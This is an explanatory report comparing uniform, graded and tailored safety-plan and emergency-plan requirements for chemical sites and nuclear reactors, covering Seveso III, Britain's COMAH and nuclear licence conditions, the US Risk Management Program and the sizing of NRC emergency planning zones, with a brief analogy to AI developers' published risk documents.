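# Uniform and tailored safety-plan requirements for hazardous facilities and AI deployments

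## What safety plans and emergency plans for hazardous facilities are

A hazardous facility is a site, such as a chemical works, an oil platform or a nuclear power station, where an accident could kill people or do lasting damage to the environment. The law usually requires the operator, the organisation that runs the facility and is responsible for its safety, to write plans for accidents. In a safety plan, the operator explains how it will prevent serious accidents. An emergency plan sets out who will do what, inside and outside the facility, if one happens.

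Lawmakers can set the same requirements for every plan, or have officials examine each facility and decide what its plan needs. Uniform requirements are easy to write and enforce, but they don't account for differences between sites. Suppose two plants hold the same amount of the same toxic gas, one beside a city and the other in a desert. A leak at the first could drift over thousands of homes, while a leak at the second might reach only the staff, who may be an hour's drive from the nearest hospital. Tailoring each plan to its site takes more work and leaves more to the judgement of officials.

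Real sites can be at the crowded end of that range. In 2011 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reported that more than 250,000 people lived within 10 miles of the Indian Point nuclear station in New York, and 17 million within 50 miles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has long preferred sites with few people around them. In July 2026 the NRC proposed in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* to keep that preference but allow reactors in more crowded areas where an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justifies them.

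### Hazard, risk and the shortage of accidents

European Union law on chemical sites has precise terms for what the two plants share and where they differ. *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) covers sites that hold listed substances above set quantities, but excludes radiation hazards. It is usually called Seveso III, after the Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The directive defines a hazard as the intrinsic property of a dangerous substance or physical situation that gives it the potential to do damage, and risk as the likelihood that a specific effect will occur within a specified period or in specified circumstances.

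By these definitions, the city plant and the desert plant present the same hazard, but whether they present the same risk depends on the effect being considered. The chance that a leak kills a worker in a given year may be the same at both plants, but the chance that it kills a hundred residents is far higher at the city plant. Operators must therefore notify the authorities of the site's contents and its immediate surroundings, including any neighbouring plant that could set off an accident or make one worse. Surroundings also change after a plant opens, so the directive makes governments control new housing, roads and public places near existing sites.

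Such risks are hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare. In the Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a committee of the US National Academies observed that regulations come under scrutiny after an incident, although their effect is inherently difficult to assess when they are meant to reduce failures that hardly ever happen. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, presenting the study, stressed that regulators struggle to tell from numbers whether their rules are reducing the risk.

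Suppose a fleet of 100 plants suffers one catastrophe per 10,000 plant-years, and a new rule halves this rate. Over twenty years, or 2,000 plant-years, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.2 without the rule and 0.1 with it. The chance of seeing none is about 82 per cent without the rule and 90 per cent with it. A regulator who saw no catastrophes in those twenty years could therefore learn almost nothing about whether the rule had worked.

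Operators of American nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes of rising severity: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Lochbaum (2015), in *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants*, counted 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing more severe. The most recent site area emergency at that time was in February 2006, when workers at the LaSalle plant could not at first confirm that three control rods had fully entered the reactor core after an automatic shutdown.

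Regulators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the condition of equipment, performance in rehearsals and near misses. They also pool data on the accidents that do occur. Under the European Union directive, member states report major accidents that meet set criteria to the European Commission within a year, and the reports go into a common database. Pooling enlarges the sample, but the plants differ, so someone still has to judge how relevant a fire at one refinery is to another.

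### Preventing an accident and responding to one

Seveso III requires operators to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Every covered site needs a written policy for preventing accidents. Operators of "upper-tier" sites, which hold larger quantities of dangerous substances, must also produce a safety report demonstrating that they have identified the possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures. This report is similar to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough in its setting. Upper-tier sites also need an internal emergency plan, which the operator writes for measures on the site, and an external emergency plan, which public authorities write for measures outside it.

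Some measures prevent accidents, such as a backup generator that keeps a reactor's cooling pumps running. Others limit the harm an accident causes, such as advice to stay indoors, which reduces the radiation dose people receive. The emergency plan for the Edwin I. Hatch plant in Georgia, which Lochbaum obtained through a freedom-of-information request, includes a table showing how much different shelters reduce exposure to a passing radioactive cloud. Someone inside a wooden house receives 90 per cent of the outdoor exposure, someone in its basement receives 60 per cent, and someone in a car gets no protection.

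Nuclear engineers arrange these measures in layers and call this "defence in depth". The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, distinguishes five levels. At the first, operators try to avoid failures. At the second, they detect failures and control abnormal operation, and at the third, they control the accidents that the plant's designers allowed for. At the fourth, they try to stop an accident from getting worse in severe conditions. The fifth begins when large amounts of radioactive material have escaped, and consists of reducing the harm outside the plant. The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) keeps this scheme.

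Emergency planners start from the assumption that the earlier levels have failed. In his presentation *Modernizing Emergency Planning Regulations*, Todd Smith, a senior adviser at the NRC, explains that planners focus less on how likely an accident is than on having the right capabilities in place once it has happened. Expected harm is the probability of a release multiplied by the harm it would do. Prevention reduces the probability, and response reduces the harm. A planner who skimps on sirens because the reactor is reliable counts that reliability twice and will lack the sirens needed if a release occurs.

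The assumption does not settle which accident to prepare for, or how far from the site to prepare. Smith himself lists accident likelihood as a factor an applicant may consider when sizing the emergency planning zone, the area around a reactor for which authorities prepare protective measures in advance (generally about 10 miles in radius for large American reactors). Seveso III lets an authority dispense with the external plan if it gives reasons based on the safety report. This waiver is meant for sites that could not create a major-accident hazard beyond their boundary, so a low probability alone would not qualify a site. The waiver therefore does not seem to conflict with the IAEA's position that confidence in the earlier levels is no ground for dismissing off-site plans. Greenpeace's *India's Nuclear Disaster Plans, Out-Dated and Inadequate* (2016) quotes that IAEA passage against the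 Indian authorities.

### The life of a plan

Nuclear plants in the United States are a convenient example because federal rules set out each stage. The rules rely on licences, inspections and exercises. A licence is the regulator's permission to build or run a facility, on conditions the operator must keep meeting. In an inspection, the authority checks, on site or in the records, whether the operator is doing what the rules and its own plan require. In an exercise, staff and officials rehearse their response to a simulated accident while evaluators watch.

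The operator writes the first draft of an emergency plan. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50*, a company outlines its plan when it applies to build a reactor and submits the full version when it applies to run one. The plan names the people who will take charge and describes how they will assess a release, whom they will notify and how they will train. It also sets the "emergency action levels", the instrument readings and plant conditions that trigger each class of emergency. At the Hatch nuclear plant, losing grid power to essential circuits for more than 15 minutes is classed as an "unusual event". The operator declares an alert if only one backup source remains, and a site area emergency if that source also fails. If the blackout continues, the operator declares a general emergency.

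The operator must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications and notify state and local agencies within another 15. The warning system should then be able to alert the public in about 15 more. If each step took the full time allowed, residents would hear the sirens about 45 minutes after the first indications in the control room.

When a plan is drafted, the operator knows far more than anyone else about what the reactor contains, how the equipment tends to fail and who is on shift overnight (at Hatch, at least 26 people, with 17 more due within an hour). Workers well below management hold some of this knowledge, and the European directive requires operators to consult their personnel, including long-term subcontractors, when they write the internal plan. However, an operator that knows its plant well can still plan from a wrong assumption. Lochbaum notes that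 minimum staffing at American plants was based on the assumption that an emergency would strike one reactor at a time. In 2011, several reactors at Fukushima, in Japan, were in trouble at once.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency plans* section bars the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission from issuing an initial operating licence for a power reactor unless it finds "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in an emergency. For most plants, reviewers compare the plans with 16 planning standards, which range from warning the public to medical care for contaminated casualties. An applicant whose plans fall short of a standard may still argue that the deficiency is not significant for its plant.

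A reviewer sees plans from many plants and can recognise a weak one, but depends on the operator for the details of each plant. European law therefore puts the burden of proof on the operator, who must be able to show at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. Inspectors check whether the safety report matches conditions on the site. They visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority has set a different inspection programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

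State and local governments run the roads, schools and hospitals around a nuclear plant, so they write the off-site part of its emergency plan. This arrangement dates from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document *Federal, State, Tribal, and Local Responsibilities*, the accident showed that plants and governments needed to coordinate better. Operators have since had to submit the state and local plans along with their own. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges whether the off-site plans are adequate, and the NRC takes FEMA's finding as correct unless someone rebuts it.

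The operator and the local authorities exchange information. The operator calculates how long an evacuation would take and gives the authorities the estimate. It checks the population every year, and must redo the calculation if growth has lengthened the longest evacuation time by 25 per cent or 30 minutes, whichever is less. In an emergency, the operator makes recommendations to the officials, who decide what to do. Neither the operator nor the NRC can order anyone to evacuate, take shelter or swallow potassium iodide tablets.

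State and local governments can also refuse to take part in emergency planning. The operator may then propose its own plan for the off-site response, and the NRC may license the plant if that plan gives reasonable assurance of public safety. In judging the plan, the NRC may presume that officials who declined to plan would generally follow the operator's plan in an emergency. Opponents of the plant can rebut this presumption, for instance by producing a workable government plan that officials would use instead. The rule keeps a local refusal from automatically blocking a license, but it relies on officials who may never have rehearsed their roles.

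Before FEMA approves an off-site plan, the state, the local governments and the operator must carry out a joint exercise, and at least one public meeting for residents must take place near the plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Review and Approval of State and Local Radiological Emergency Plans and Preparedness* gives FEMA 48 hours after the exercise to brief participants on the preliminary results. Further exercises follow every two years. NRC inspectors observe the plant's staff, and FEMA evaluates the authorities. Operators vary the scenarios over an eight-year cycle and must include an accident with little or no release, so that participants do not come to expect a large release in every exercise. After each exercise, the operator must correct the weaknesses identified in the critique.

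Exercises reveal things that no party knew beforehand, such as whether messages arrive and whether two agencies have each assumed that the other would send the buses. They provide good evidence only about the organisations that take part. Lochbaum's main complaint was that exercises leave out the public, and that planners assume untrained residents will all hear the sirens and know what to do. He also wanted some exercises to simulate a disagreement between federal and state officials over how far to evacuate. During the Fukushima accident, the US government advised its own citizens to leave a larger area than the Japanese authorities had evacuated.

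A plan keeps changing after approval, as staff leave and towns grow. The operator may make many changes on its own, but one that would reduce the plan's effectiveness needs the NRC's prior approval through a licence amendment. The operator first judges which kind of change it is making, so the safeguard depends partly on inspectors, who routinely review plan changes, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Emergency Preparedness and Response*. FEMA makes a similar distinction for off-site plans. The state simply notifies FEMA of a minor change, such as a new telephone number. FEMA reviews a significant change as it would a first submission, though it may waive steps such as the public meeting. If FEMA finds that an approved plan has become inadequate, the state has four months to correct the fault or propose an acceptable way of doing so. If it does neither, FEMA withdraws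 its approval and informs the NRC.

AI developers recently reached the first of these stages. New laws require some of them to publish documents on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models, and lawmakers face the same choice about what to require of each developer. One model may answer customers' questions for a shop and also help to run an electricity grid. Its capabilities are the same in both places, as the gas is in the two plants, but the damage a failure could do depends heavily on where the operator deploys the model.

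## What makes a requirement uniform, graded or tailored

The emergency rules for American nuclear plants are uniform in some respects and tailored in others. Every operator has the same 15 minutes to declare an emergency, but the instrument readings that trigger the declaration depend on the reactor, and the off-site plan depends on local roads and hospitals. Asking whether such rules are "uniform or tailored" runs together four questions:

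- Do all operators have the same duty?
- Do operators who comply end up with the same plan or equipment?
- Who fits the requirement to the site: the legislature, the regulator, the operator or the local authority?
- When do they do it: before anyone applies, when a facility seeks permission, or while it is running?

A uniform requirement has the same content for every operator it covers. Lawmakers set the content of a graded requirement in advance for each of several classes of operator, grouped by a measure such as the quantity of a substance on site. The content of a tailored requirement depends on an assessment of the particular facility.

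The terms "uniform", "graded" and "tailored" describe what an operator must do, not how safe the result is. A rule can require the same valve in a city plant and a desert plant without making the two equally safe.

### Four types of rule

The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter of their 2018 report on high-hazard industries, classifies rules in two ways. A rule can require a means, an action the operator must take, or an end, a result the operator must achieve or avoid. A rule can also apply at the micro level, to one contributor to a problem, or at the macro level, to the problem as a whole. American car regulation has rules at both levels. Hundreds of safety standards each address one factor in crashes, such as lighting or braking, while the fuel economy rules set an average for a manufacturer's whole fleet and let the manufacturer choose each car's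 weight and engine.

Together the two distinctions give four types of rule, shown here with an example of each for a chemical plant.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| **Macro** | Analyse the plant's risks and run a safety management programme | Design and maintain the plant so that hazardous substances do not escape |

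The valve rule is uniform in nearly every sense. All operators have the same duty and install the same equipment, which an inspector can check at a glance. Plants meet the same emissions limit by different methods. The limit itself can also vary if the regulator lets firms trade emission permits, because it then depends on how many permits each firm holds.

The duty to prevent escapes is a single sentence that applies to everyone, but each operator must work out what it requires at its own plant. The authorities may not check whether the operator's precautions are adequate until something has gone wrong, when they impose a penalty or a court awards damages. The prospect of liability can still lead to specific precautions. The National Academies give the example of the small signs cleaners put out on wet floors.

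Rules often mix these types. A regulator may require workers to wear protective equipment (a means) that has passed a test for resistance to fire and impact (an end). Regulators also tend to combine management requirements with rules aimed at particular sources of risk. Classifying each requirement separately is therefore safer than calling a whole body of regulation uniform or tailored.

### Why the report avoids the usual labels

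Most regulators would call the valve rule "prescriptive" and the emissions limit "performance-based". The study began in 2015 under the title *Performance-Based Safety Regulation* and was meant to compare the two kinds. The committee dropped both labels from its classification, partly because "prescriptive" tends to sound bad and "performance-based" good.

The other reason was that "performance-based" is ambiguous. Some professionals also use it for rules that require a management system, because those rules leave firms free to choose their own precautions. But such rules do prescribe actions in the ordinary sense. A firm must carry out the risk analysis and write the plan, and can't substitute something else that it thinks would work better. The rules also don't require any measured performance. The Transportation Research Board report points out that a firm doesn't have to show that it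 has had fewer major accidents. The rules are based on the presumption that steady attention to risk makes catastrophes less likely, even where nobody can prove the reduction.

The terms "prescriptive" and "performance-based" are still used inconsistently, even for the same rules. The Risk Management Program is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) main set of accident-prevention rules for chemical plants. On 2 March 2026 the law firm DLA Piper published *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program*. Two days later the National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* described the programme as "performance-based". Both labels have some basis, since the programme requires many plants to review their hazards and train their staff but lets them decide what to do about most of the hazards they find.

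### One duty, many plans

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) gave such rules the name many scholars now use. Management-based regulation directs organisations to plan towards a public goal and gives them flexibility in how they reach it. The paper's examples came from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Typically a firm must analyse its risks, compare ways of controlling them, put the preferred controls in place, train its staff and audit the results.

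If a law puts this duty on both of the toxic-gas plants, their operators could comply with plans that have little in common. The city operator might keep less gas on site and connect its leak detectors to sirens in the surrounding streets. The desert operator might build a sealed shelter for its staff and train some of them as paramedics.

A management-based requirement thus imposes the same duty on every firm but lets the resulting plans differ. A legislature therefore does not always have to choose between uniformity and tailoring, but it must decide who will do the tailoring. In an earlier working paper, Coglianese and Lazer (2001) described the approach as moving discretion from the regulator to the regulated firm. The government still supplies general guidelines for judging the firm's management.

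Applying those guidelines is hard, because people disagree about what good management is. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that regulators have to step in at several stages of production, which ties them to firms more closely than other forms of regulation do. Under a management rule, inspectors must be able to tell whether a hazard analysis has missed something, which takes more expertise than recognising a required valve, and many agencies are short of inspectors who have it. Small firms may also have to hire someone to do the analysis.

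### Graded requirements: the European and British tiers

Seveso III grades its requirements in two tiers, according to the quantity of dangerous substances on a site. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains in *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* that the British regulations implement the directive, apart from its rules on land-use planning. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* set the thresholds for substances in the most acutely toxic category at 5 tonnes for the lower tier and 20 tonnes for the upper tier.

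A plant that holds 19 tonnes of such a substance and nothing else on the list belongs to the lower tier. The main document in that tier is the accident prevention policy, which the operator must carry out through a safety management system.

With one more tonne, the operator would also have to produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan, and send safety information to everyone likely to be in the area an accident could affect. The local authority would normally have to write an external emergency plan. A 5 per cent increase in the quantity of gas therefore triggers most of the paperwork and nearly all the formal emergency preparation. A plant with 4.9 tonnes, just below the bottom of the tier, falls outside these regulations, although general British safety law still requires its operator to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable.

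An operator who plans to alter a lower-tier plant so that it holds 20 tonnes, the upper threshold, must send the authorities a safety report and wait for their conclusions before making the change. The operator must count toward the threshold any listed substance it expects to hold and any that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control.

A threshold like this gives operators a reason to stay just below it. That may improve safety if they store less gas. But if they make up the difference with more frequent deliveries, each extra delivery adds a chance of a spill, which the tier does not reflect.

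A site's tier determines which documents it needs, but people who know the site decide much of the content. Even the accident prevention policy, which is required at both tiers, must be proportionate to the site's hazards. For an upper-tier site, the operator writes the internal plan before operation starts. The local authority then normally has six months from receiving the operator's information to write the external plan, or up to nine with the regulator's agreement. Each must review and test its plan at least every three years. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* therefore set graded duties that produce tailored documents, and at least two different bodies do the tailoring.

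### Graded requirements: the American programme levels

Tiers based on quantity alone would put a city plant and a desert plant in the same class if they held the same amount of a hazardous chemical. The American Risk Management Program uses quantity to determine whether its rules apply, then sorts each industrial process into one of three levels, mainly by its industry and the harm it could do to the public.

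Program 1 is the lightest level. Under the criteria in eCFR, the online edition of the federal code, a process qualifies if it passes three tests:

- In the past five years, no accidental release from it has caused death, injury or environmental clean-up work outside the site.
- Its worst-case release would not reach any "public receptor", such as a house or a school.
- The operator has coordinated emergency procedures with local responders.

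Program 3, the most demanding level, covers processes in certain industries and those subject to the process safety standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. A process that qualifies for Program 1 stays there even if it belongs to one of the Program 3 industries, according to EPA's *Process that meets Program 1 requirements and Program 3 applicability*. All other processes go into Program 2.

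The desert plant could well be in Program 1 and the city plant in Program 3. Beyond the duties that apply to every site, the desert operator would mainly have to analyse and report its worst case, give its five-year accident history and certify that it meets the Program 1 criteria. A Program 2 operator also needs a prevention programme that includes a hazard review, operating procedures, training, maintenance and compliance audits, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011). EPA based the Program 3 duties, including more formal hazard analyses, on OSHA's standard, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

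The Program 1 tests cover only offsite harm, so the desert plant's workers depend on OSHA's rules for protection.

Each process has its own level, so one site can have several. *RMP Program Elements*, a guide from Rhode Island's environmental regulator (DEM), explains that each process needs to meet only the requirements of its own level, and that the operator reports on all the processes in a single plan. But an operator can't put the riskier part of a process in a separate level, because EPA guidance applies the highest level that fits any section of a process to the whole process.

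A plant near the Program 1 boundary can change class even if nothing changes on site. Suppose the worst-case cloud would travel 2 miles and the nearest house is 2.1 miles away. If someone builds a house at 1.9 miles, the process no longer qualifies for Program 1, and the operator needs a full prevention programme. In Britain, a plant's tier depends on its stock of chemicals, so new houses nearby don't affect it.

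The American levels are graded rather than tailored, even though they rely on a worst-case calculation for a particular site. The calculation is a more sensitive measure than tonnage, but it only decides which class a process belongs to. EPA had already fixed the duties of each class.

A plant with slightly less than the threshold quantity falls outside all three levels. It still has a general duty under the Clean Air Act to prevent releases of hazardous substances, which is the macro-ends rule in the table above. No official specifies in advance what that duty means for the plant. The National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) reports that EPA issued a rule in September 2026 clarifying that federal operating permits need not include this duty. The programme's accident-prevention rules can still go into those permits.

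Regulators can also redraw the classes, for example by the age of a process or a facility's accident record. Amendments from 2024 require Program 3 operators in oil refining and chemical manufacturing to study whether safer technology is available. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published in February, would drop that duty for existing processes and apply it to new Program 3 processes in every industry. One option in the proposal would require outside audits only at Program 2 and 3 facilities with two reportable accidents in five years. The law firm Spencer Fane wrote in August, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, that it expected a final rule before the end of the year.

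Some American rules sort facilities by both quantity and location. EPA's rules on response plans for spills into water apply only to facilities that could hold at least 1,000 times the reportable quantity of a listed substance and lie within half a mile of navigable water or a channel leading to it. Facilities that meet both conditions must then check whether they meet further criteria for substantial harm. The National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that EPA has postponed the deadline for these plans from June 2027 to June 2030.

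### Britain's standard nuclear licence conditions

British nuclear sites are harder to classify. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 requires the Office for Nuclear Regulation to attach whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. As 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) explains, this gives the regulator broad discretion. It could therefore write a different set of conditions for every site, but it attaches the same 36 standard conditions to power stations, fuel factories and waste stores.

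Most of these conditions set a goal. Throughout the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), the licensee "shall make and implement adequate arrangements". Condition 11 applies this requirement to accidents and emergencies. The licensee must consult any outside body whose help it would need, instruct its staff in their emergency duties and rehearse the arrangements. It may decide how often to rehearse unless the regulator specifies an interval. Arrangements that are adequate at a waste store may be inadequate at a reactor, and in *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells applicants to make their arrangements proportionate to the hazards of the site.

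So far this is a management-based requirement, but the regulator may also call in any part of the emergency arrangements for approval, and the licensee may not alter an approved part without permission. Condition 23 works similarly for the running of the plant. The licensee produces a safety case and must keep to the operating limits derived from it, and the regulator can fix those limits by approving them. The site then has a tailored requirement in the strict sense, a binding rule based on an assessment of that one facility and brought into force through the uniform condition.

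The conditions also set some details that are the same everywhere. Every licensee needs a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including someone independent of the licensee's operations, and at least five members must attend each meeting. However, certain defence sites run by AWE, the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads, have their own version of the standard condition on property transactions.

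Timing varies by condition. An applicant must have its arrangements for training, management systems and a few other basic matters working when it applies for a licence, but it can develop others later, as it moves towards commissioning and operation.

### A uniform rule with many exemptions

In 2024 the US government adopted a rule to protect communities near petrochemical plants from toxic air pollution. The Trump administration has since exempted scores of plants and is working to rewrite the rule, according to *A Hard-Won Rule to Cut Chemical Plant Pollution Is Being Unraveled* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. The rule limits routine pollution, so it is not an accident plan, but it raises the same problem of definition.

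The requirement remains uniform on paper, because its content is the same for every plant it still binds. The exemptions make the system tailored in practice if officials examine each plant and set other conditions that suit it. If officials release a plant and put nothing in the rule's place, they narrow the rule's coverage without tailoring it. The result isn't graded either, because no one fixed the classes in advance.

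An exemption can be part of tailoring. For example, authorities can waive the external emergency plan for chemical sites with no major-accident hazard beyond their boundary. In Britain they must put their reasons in writing and can withdraw the waiver. An outsider can see which fact about the site justified the decision and ask whether it is still true.

The table sets the main examples against the four questions.

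| Example | Same duty for all? | Same result? | Who fits it to the site? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required type of valve | Yes | Yes | Nobody; the regulator picks one type for all | When the regulator writes the rule |
| Emissions limit | Yes, unless firms trade permits | Same limit, different methods | Operator | During design and operation |
| Duty to analyse risks and manage safety | Yes | No | Operator, under the regulator's guidelines | At first planning and each review |
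| General duty to prevent releases | Yes | No | Operator; regulator or court may judge it | In advance by the operator, often after an accident by the authorities |
| Seveso and COMAH tiers | Within each tier | No | Operator and, for the external plan, local authority | Tiers in advance; plans site by site |
| Risk Management Program levels | Within each level | No | Operator | Levels in advance; a process can change level later |
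| British nuclear licence conditions | Almost entirely | No, apart from details such as committee size | Licensee; regulator can approve and fix the content | From the licence application onwards |
| Air pollution rule with exemptions | Only for plants without an exemption | No | Federal government, if it sets substitute conditions | After adopting the rule |

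## How large the emergency planning zone around a reactor should be

The emergency planning zone, the area around a reactor where emergency measures are prepared in advance, is the clearest example of an American safety requirement that has moved between uniform, graded and tailored forms. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting the zone shrink from a radius of about 10 miles to as little as 2 around large reactors, and end at the site boundary around small ones.

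A circle with a 10-mile radius covers about 314 square miles, 25 times the area of a circle with a 2-mile radius (about 12.6 square miles). If the 250,000 people within 10 miles of Indian Point had been spread evenly, about 10,000 would have lived within 2 miles.

### From a release to a distance

To decide how far the zone should extend, planners start with the source term, which is how much of each radioactive substance an accident would release and when. Gases such as xenon escape most easily, followed by volatile substances such as iodine. Most other materials in the core are solids and tend to stay there.

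Planners then model how the weather would carry the release and calculate the projected dose, which is what people would receive if nobody took protective action. American planners measure it in rem, while most other countries use millisieverts (1 rem equals 10 millisieverts). The average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from natural sources and medical procedures.

A protective action guide is the projected dose at which officials should act. EPA recommends evacuation or sheltering when the projected dose over four days reaches 1 to 5 rem. The guide does not mark a safe dose, and a plan cannot guarantee that everyone will stay below it, since people close to the plant may receive far more before they can leave.

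The distance depends heavily on the source term. Suppose the projected dose is 1 rem at 2 miles and falls in proportion to distance raised to the power 1.5. If the release is twice as large as planners assumed, the 1-rem line moves out to 2 × 2^(2/3) miles, or about 3.2 miles, and the area inside it becomes about two and a half times as large. Release estimates for different kinds of accident at one reactor can differ by much more than a factor of two.

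### Why 10 miles for the plume and 50 for food

In the 1970s, licensing rules required off-site planning only in a "low-population zone" that reached about 3 miles from the plant, as Hastie recounts. In 1976, state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident they should prepare for. The NRC and EPA formed a task force to answer them. Its report, *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans* (Collins, Grimes and Galpin, 1978), is better known as NUREG-0396.

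The task force declined to base planning on a single accident. Accidents differ in kind as well as size, and the options ranged from no planning at all, because a serious release was unlikely, to planning for the worst accident physically possible. The task force considered four ways of setting a limit between those extremes.

The task force considered matching the risk from reactors, meaning probability multiplied by consequences, to the risks of other hazards. But emergency planners did not calculate those other risks, and the method might have required the task force to decide what level of risk was acceptable, which it considered outside its job. It also considered choosing a probability below which an accident would not justify a plan. The difficulty was that society already tolerated much more likely non-nuclear accidents of similar severity without any specific planning. Collins and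 colleagues conceded that planning for reactor accidents was a response to public perceptions, and called it "a matter of prudence rather than necessity".

The task force also considered cost-effectiveness, measured as money spent per injury or illness averted. It rejected this because the cost of plans was hard to estimate and nobody could value their benefit without an actual accident. It instead based the zone's size on the consequences of a spectrum of accidents, "tempered by probability considerations". The result was a distance, which officials could easily understand, and governments near different plants would do similar amounts of planning.

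The spectrum included "design-basis" accidents, which a plant's safety systems must be able to control, and "Class 9" accidents, in which the core melts or the containment building fails. Regulators thought Class 9 accidents so improbable that they did not require designers to make specific provision for them. The task force relied on the NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study for the likelihood and size of these accidents, but acknowledged that the study was of limited use for the specific features of any one plant or site.

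A radius of about 10 miles met a different aim for each part of the spectrum:

- In design-basis accidents, it took in the places where doses could be expected to exceed the guides in unfavourable weather.
- In the less severe core melts, doses beyond it would not exceed the guides.
- In the worst core melts, preparation inside it would substantially reduce early deaths and injuries.

Harm could therefore reach beyond the 10-mile line. The task force assumed that, in the worst case, officials could extend protective measures beyond it by improvising on existing arrangements.

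The zone for food and water is larger because a cow grazes a wide area and concentrates radioactive iodine in its milk. A deposit too thin to endanger someone standing in the field can still endanger a child who drinks the milk. The task force chose about 50 miles because it expected health officials to recommend measures, such as moving cows onto stored feed, at a projected dose as low as 1.5 rem to an infant's thyroid. Under the existing guide of 10 rem, it would have accepted about 25 miles. The stricter guide doubled the radius and quadrupled the area for the same accident.

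A major release might start anywhere from half an hour to a day after the first failure, and the plume would then take one to four hours to travel 10 miles. Officials might have no time to work out a response for people near the plant, so they needed to decide some measures beforehand.

The recommendation was otherwise modest, calling for no special fallout shelters, stockpiles of clean clothing or public participation in exercises. Local planners could adjust the circle to fit roads, hills and political boundaries, so zones with nearly the same radius had outlines tailored to their sites.

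### The 1980 rule

The NRC wrote the two zones into its regulations after the accident at Three Mile Island. It concluded from the accident that good siting and engineering were not enough without the ability to protect people during an accident. Cutchin (1980), a lawyer for the agency's staff, sent the new rule to a licensing board three days after its publication, and the rule took effect that November.

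The rule required operators to submit state and local plans. From April 1981, running plants could also be closed if officials found serious deficiencies in emergency preparedness and nobody corrected them within four months. The NRC acknowledged that a plant might have to stop operating because a state or county failed to act. It compared this with the power local governments already had over land use, but noted that they would have to keep renewing their commitment to the plan, whereas a siting decision is made only once.

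The NRC received more than 200 comment letters. Some commenters wanted 10 miles to be a maximum. Others asked the NRC to delete its references to NUREG-0396 so that lawyers could not argue over the report's meaning in licensing hearings. The NRC kept the reference, and it was still in the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that tracks federal rules, in August 2026.

Plans for large plants must meet 16 planning standards. Four standards on organisation cover who is responsible for what, who staffs the plant's emergency team, what outside help is available and who keeps the plan up to date. Six on information and equipment cover emergency classification, notification, communications, public education, emergency facilities and the assessment of releases. The other six cover protective measures, radiation limits for emergency workers, medical care, recovery, exercises and training.

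The four emergency classes connect events in the control room to the protective action guides. In an unusual event, the operator expects no release that would require action off the site. In an alert, any release should produce only a small fraction of the doses in the guides. A site area emergency may produce doses above the guides only within the site boundary, while a general emergency may produce them beyond it. Authorities begin the planned protective actions in the 10-mile zone as soon as the operator declares a general emergency, without waiting for measurements.

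Not every reactor got the 10-mile zone. The NRC could set the zones case by case for gas-cooled reactors and for any reactor with less than 250 megawatts of thermal power (the heat a reactor produces, about a third of which a power station turns into electricity). In joint guidance, the NRC and FEMA suggested a radius of about 5 miles for the few small plants then operating.

For research reactors of up to 50 megawatts, guidance set a separate scale of zones, from the area under the reactor chief's direct control to 800 metres beyond it. So by the early 1980s American practice already included a uniform distance for large reactors, a graded scale for research reactors, and tailored zones for reactors that fitted neither category.

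### The 2023 alternative

Developers now want to build reactors that differ from the plants of the 1970s. Some are small modular reactors, meant to be partly built in factories, and others are cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal instead of water. The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) gave these developers an alternative to the 1980 requirements. The agency cited smaller and slower releases, which leave more time to respond, and a reduced need for exemptions. Regulating by exemption has its own critics.

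Under the alternative, the zone is the area that meets two tests. First, the projected dose there would exceed 1 rem over the 96 hours after a release begins. To apply this test, the applicant considers the likelihood of accidents, their source terms and timing, and the weather. Second, people there would need protective measures that officials had decided on beforehand and could start at once.

A reactor's worst plausible accidents might give a projected dose of 3 rem half a mile from the plant, but only after two days of slow heating. The dose test alone would put that point inside the zone, because the dose is above 1 rem. The applicant could still argue that the point does not meet the prompt-action test, because officials would have time to measure the release, decide and move people. That argument would fail if the same dose could arrive within two hours.

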